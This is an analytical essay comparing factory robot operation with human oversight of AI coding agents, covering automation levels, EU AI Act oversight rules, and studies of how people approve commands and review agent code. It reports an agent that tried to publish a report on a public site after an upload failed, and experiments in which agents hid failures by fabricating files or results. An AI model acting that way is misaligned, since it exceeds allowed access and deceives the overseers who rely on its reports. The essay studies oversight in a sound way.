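*The impact of new technology on job design and work organisation* (Burnes, 1985) examined how companies selected and introduced computer-controlled machine tools, with special attention to the values, beliefs, self-interest and power of the people involved. This broadens Shaiken's explanation, because other groups besides managers also had interests to protect. Engineers might have wanted to keep programming, and maintenance workers might have objected when operators took over part of their trade.

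The Sheffield studies support half of Shaiken's argument. The assembly machines in the 1990 study ran under both specialist and operator control, so the technology did not require operators only to watch. The studies do not establish why managers had preferred specialist control. If operator control reduces downtime, managers who chose specialist control gave up some output, perhaps to keep control of the workforce. They may also have believed that specialists were safer and more reliable, or never considered another arrangement. Evidence of their motives would have to come from records of the decisions, such as minutes showing that managers rejected a cheaper plan because it gave operators too much power.

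Argote's study also suggests that automation does not always remove skill. The operators lost the handling, which was tiring, and gained programming. Management raised the grade of the job, though workers still considered the grade and its pay too low. But these operators were only three volunteers, whom the company had selected for a prestigious first robot. Operators of later robots in the same plant might have just pressed a start button and called a programmer for everything else.

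Evidence from whole companies suggests that workers do not generally lose skill. Patterson, West and Wall (2004), in *Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance*, studied 80 manufacturers. Those that made more use of integrated manufacturing, which combines computer-controlled technology with low inventories and quality management, also did more to enrich jobs and develop workers' skills. This association cannot show that the technology led to better jobs. Companies that already trusted their workers may have found the new methods easier to adopt, and others could still have used the same machines to narrow jobs.

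Giving workers more authority also became a popular policy, at least in name. Wall, Wood and Leach cite a survey of 564 British manufacturers, published in 1999, in which 72% reported at least some use of "empowerment" but only 23% used it extensively. Four years later, the share of extensive users had nearly doubled. Empowerment covers much more than repairing machines, so these figures do not show how many operators could fix a robot.

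*Automation and Work through a Qualitative Lens*, a review of close studies of particular workplaces, criticizes econometric research on automation for relying on simplistic indicators such as the number of robots. Two plants might each buy 50 robots, but operators might reprogram them at one plant and only be allowed to stop them at the other. The plants would look identical in a count of robots. If workers' autonomy rose at one and fell at the other, an average could hide both changes. To measure operators' autonomy, researchers need to ask who may restart a robot, correct its position or change its program, and how often those people do so.

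Robots that learn from people make the division of work harder to define. An operator who showed a robot like those in *Recova* how to free a jammed part would both clear a fault and change what the robot does on later shifts. A plant that lets operators clear jams but reserves programming for engineers would have to decide which rule applies.

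## From factory robots to the oversight of autonomous systems

A software developer who supervises an AI agent now does a job much like a robot operator's. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing, testing and correcting code. The developer gives it a goal, watches some of its work, approves or refuses certain actions, and takes over when it fails. Lawmakers and researchers call this human oversight, which is people's duty and ability to monitor, understand, and correct or stop an autonomous system. The similarity does not show that ideas about one job influenced ideas about the other, and findings about one may not hold for the other.

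### Where ideas about oversight came from

The documented line of influence begins with Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea vehicles, which set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the levels but applied them separately to four functions, so a system can be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another. The table applies the four functions to a jammed screw feeder and to a coding agent.

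| Function | Assembly cell | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A sensor detects that no screw has arrived | The agent reads files and error messages |
| Analyzing information | The controller works out that the feeder has jammed | The agent works out which part of the program causes the error |
| Choosing an action | The operator decides to shake the feed track | The agent proposes a correction and the developer approves it |
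| Carrying out the action | The track shakes | The agent edits the file and runs the tests |

Designers who use the model first propose a level for each function. They then consider how that level would affect the people involved, including their workload, awareness of what is happening, complacency and skill. Finally, they adjust the level according to how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. In the feeder example, the controller could decide to shake the track if a useless shake delays work by only two seconds, but the operator should decide if shaking sometimes bends the track.

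The levels spread well beyond their original purpose. According to STS Roundtable, Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. STS Roundtable also objects that the four functions still imply that full automation is the goal. Feng, McDonald and Zhang try to avoid that implication in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a recent scheme published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and they define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company could therefore let users make most of the decisions even when the agent is very capable.

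Research on the oversight of autonomous systems draws little on studies of factory robots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where a person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where a person authorizes an attack; and machine learning, where a person's feedback trains the system. It cites Bainbridge, the 2000 model and research on pilots and unmanned vehicles, but apparently no study of industrial robots. Research on robot operators and research on AI oversight both drew on earlier work in aviation and process control, and that is enough to explain why they raise similar questions.

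### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing, as well as certain safety components of products. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The overseer must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

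The article also requires companies to enable overseers to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Psychologists introduced that term in the 1990s in research on aircraft cockpits, so this part of the law comes from human factors engineering. The stop button resembles the one on a robot cell, but there is no documented link between the two.

Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Sheffield studies of operator control give some reason to think that authority matters.

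None of these duties applies yet. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, which postponed Article 14 but did not otherwise change it. The article will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. An ordinary coding agent is in neither group. Most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

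The amendments also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing, the European Commission must instead add the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation of 2023, with effect from August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should then need one conformity assessment per machine instead of two.

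Much of the AI in an assembly cell will probably fall outside these requirements. Under the amendments, a program used only to control quality or optimize performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The rules would therefore not normally cover a scheduling program or a camera that rejects badly assembled motors, but they could cover a program that stops the arm when it detects a hand.

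The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, has a supervision rule only for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless cart that brings parts to a cell. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may use the function only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the area where the machine moves, directly or through a camera. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and warn of any danger that requires intervention. It must not run when the supervisory function is off.

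This is much narrower than supervisory control as Sheridan defined it, because the supervisor neither plans the work nor teaches the machine. The rule also does not cover a robot arm bolted to the floor. However, the regulation requires that people be able to correct machines that learn, including fixed ones, at any time to keep them safe. A plant whose robots learned from operators' demonstrations, as those in *Recova* did, would need a way to undo any dangerous behavior the robots had learned.

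On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This political appeal created no legal duty. Control is also hard to exercise without good monitoring, because a person who can stop a system still has to know when to do so.

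Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. Some of the older research supports the complaint. Urging Mackworth's subjects to pay attention did not help, so warning people about automation bias may not achieve much either.

### A robot and an agent compared

The table compares an assembly robot with a coding agent, the kind of AI agent with the most evidence about supervision.

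| | Assembly robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is a failure visible? | A jam stops the line, but a defective part that fits does not | A failed test is visible, but wrong code that passes its tests is not |
| How fast do actions follow? | Every few seconds, in the same order | Often faster than a person can read, in an order that changes with the task |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, if the power is off before anyone reaches in | Usually, if the agent works on a copy, but a stop cannot recall data it has sent |
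| Can the supervisor judge the work? | Mostly by looking, listening or measuring | Only with enough skill to read the code or devise a good test |
| Can the system affect what the supervisor sees? | Through sensor readings and messages that engineers wrote | Through explanations, summaries and tests that the agent writes itself |

Assembly lines can also work too fast for an operator to check every part. The ten-station line in Boothroyd's example fits 100 parts a minute. But it repeats the same movements all day, so an operator can hear a change in its rhythm, as the workers at the circuit-board machine did. An agent that fixes a payment program in the morning and reorganizes a database in the afternoon has no regular pattern of work, so its supervisor cannot detect problems this way.

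A stop button is also less useful when the harm is instantaneous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, stopping the agent a second later would not have made it private again. A robot can do irreversible harm just as quickly, but only within reach of its arm, and a fence can keep people out of that space. The closest equivalent for an agent is to restrict the files, accounts and networks it can use.

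The largest difference is probably that an agent can influence what its supervisor sees. A robot's controller can mask a worn gripper by compensating for it, but it does not write a plausible account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting sources or fabricating files. They also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not measure it. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training may reward smooth explanations over correct work.

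### Arguments about whether the findings transfer

The early findings probably extend to the supervision of AI agents, because they describe human behavior and have held across very different machines. People missed rare faults whether they were watching a clock, a flight simulator or products in a factory. The incentives are also similar, since operators who take every safeguard seriously lose production and developers who read every command lose time, usually without preventing any harm. If this argument is right, people who approve an agent's commands are likely to miss many of the dangerous ones, do worse as a session goes on, and switch off the checks when they can.

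Skeptics can reply that the two tasks have little in common beyond being called monitoring. Mackworth's subjects knew what a signal looked like and had only a moment to catch it. A developer has to work out what could be wrong with a program, but can take an hour, ask for an explanation, run experiments and undo the change the next day. Another program can also check every action without fatigue. None of the early researchers studied a machine that writes persuasive explanations, so their results could overstate how well people supervise AI agents as easily as understate it.

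### Approving commands one at a time

Anthropic tested the first of these situations with its coding agent, Claude Code, which traditionally asked for permission before running a command. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. No dangerous command actually ran.

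Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic classifier that reviews each action before the agent takes it blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but the low starting point matters more. Fresh watchers in Klein and Feltmate's examples caught at least two-thirds of the signals, while these testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early on, and rest breaks could at best return them to that rate. The decline could also reflect differences between testers. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start.

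Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands, so we cannot tell from the results whether the testers failed to recognize danger or were reluctant to refuse. But more motivated testers would have had to do several times better to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

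A second look by these testers would also have added little. They blocked six dangerous commands that the automatic check had allowed. If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands, so the two tended to miss the same ones. Sorkin and Woods had allowed for this kind of overlap in their analysis of alarms and operators. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might review them more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

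Everyday use of Claude Code is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure is worrying only in combination with the experiment. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Factory workers who climbed over a fence instead of using its gate were responding to the same kind of pressure.

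Users look more critically at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must come from changes of mind or matters of taste, so the figure does not measure how often users detect errors. Still, a developer can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a single command often makes sense only to someone who has followed all the previous ones. Bainbridge likewise wanted computers to work in ways their operators could follow.

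### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the second situation, in which people have time to investigate. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests did not reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

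Participants readily noticed the failures that the tests revealed, much as an operator notices a stopped line. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, so most of them had not stopped paying attention. But in many cases they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect by producing a nonzero balance, but testing it with a canceled charge would not have. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those, they saw the evidence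 but did not realize what it meant.

Reviewing an agent's work is closer to troubleshooting than to watching Mackworth's clock. Bereiter and Miller's maintenance experts had similar trouble, even with a machine that had visibly failed. The skeptics are therefore partly right, because the task involves much more than staying alert and research on vigilance covers only part of it. But time and tools were not enough, because participants also needed to know what to test. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

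Performance improved over the session instead of declining. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how those three programs had performed, they fixed 51% in the last three. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests and interpreted the results better. Some of the gain in this study may have come from practice, though feedback had also helped Mackworth's subjects and the operators in the study by Leach, Jackson and Wall.

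An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds in larger studies, a reliable agent would pose a problem similar to the one Parasuraman's subjects faced, because each success would make people less likely to catch the next failure.

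These rates are not direct estimates of how working developers would perform. Some defects were much harder to find than others, and participants fixed 8% of them in one task and 75% in another. Developers who know their own code may do better than people solving small exercises. They may also do worse, because two-thirds of the experiment's tasks began with defective code, and people who rarely encounter defects have less reason to look for them.

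### More freedom and more interruptions

Studies of real use show what people do, but rarely whether they should have done it. An Anthropic study published in February 2026, and reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions may have been necessary because the agent was improving, but complacency among staff could have caused the same decline.

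According to jc-aiwiki, a summary of the same study, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with more than 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one message from the user), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

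Users who approve every step can stop a mistake by refusing permission and have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run can stop one only by interrupting. The pattern therefore fits a move from approving actions to monitoring and intervening, which is what Sheridan meant by supervisory control. The pattern is also some evidence against simple complacency, since these users were still watching enough to step in once every 11 turns.

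It is weak evidence that they watched well. Nobody counted the turns in which they should have interrupted but did not. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who found the agent unreliable probably gave up earlier. The Greek Courier acknowledges that some may simply have changed the settings to suit their preferences. The harm from missing something also varies. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most of the actions in the study were low-risk and reversible, so checking them seldom may be reasonable, as Moray argued about reliable machines.

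Other companies let their agents do less before a person steps in. A study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Short runs give a person less to review at a time, but they also limit how many agents one person can supervise, just as frequent stops limit how many machines an operator can tend.

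Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, possibly because the second system gave better signs of which results were doubtful, so people could focus on those.

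### Whether a reviewer improves the result

Adding a person to an AI system does not reliably improve its decisions. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve decisions when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments used older systems, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the same pattern holds, human review would help less often. But an average over decision tasks does not settle whether a person should be able to stop a dangerous action, because that ability may be worth some loss of accuracy.

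Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result is consistent with the experiment with paid testers but adds only modest support.

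These results are stronger evidence against making a person approve every action than against human oversight in general. A company can check routine commands automatically and have people review plans, permissions and unusual cases. Anthropic's system takes a similar approach. It goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This leaves people with the rarest and most consequential decisions, the same irony Bainbridge described in earlier automation.

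There is also early evidence on whether people lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Poland who used an AI system that points out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before it was introduced and in about 22% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors were still doing the examinations themselves, whereas a person who only supervises an agent would get even less practice.

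Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from self-reports and studies of people who used AI to write or search, rather than people who supervised agents for months. The claim is plausible, but the improvement in Dissanayake's experiment suggests that people can avoid the decline if they learn how their earlier judgments turned out.

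They recommend remedies that a factory's human factors engineer would recognize: breaks, rotation, regular practice without the AI, and performance targets that do not reward people for approving quickly. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. This would let an organization measure how many errors its reviewers catch, which most usage data leave out. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch about three, and one who caught half would find ten. Like artificial faults on an assembly line, the errors would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to remove any the reviewer missed before the code went into use.
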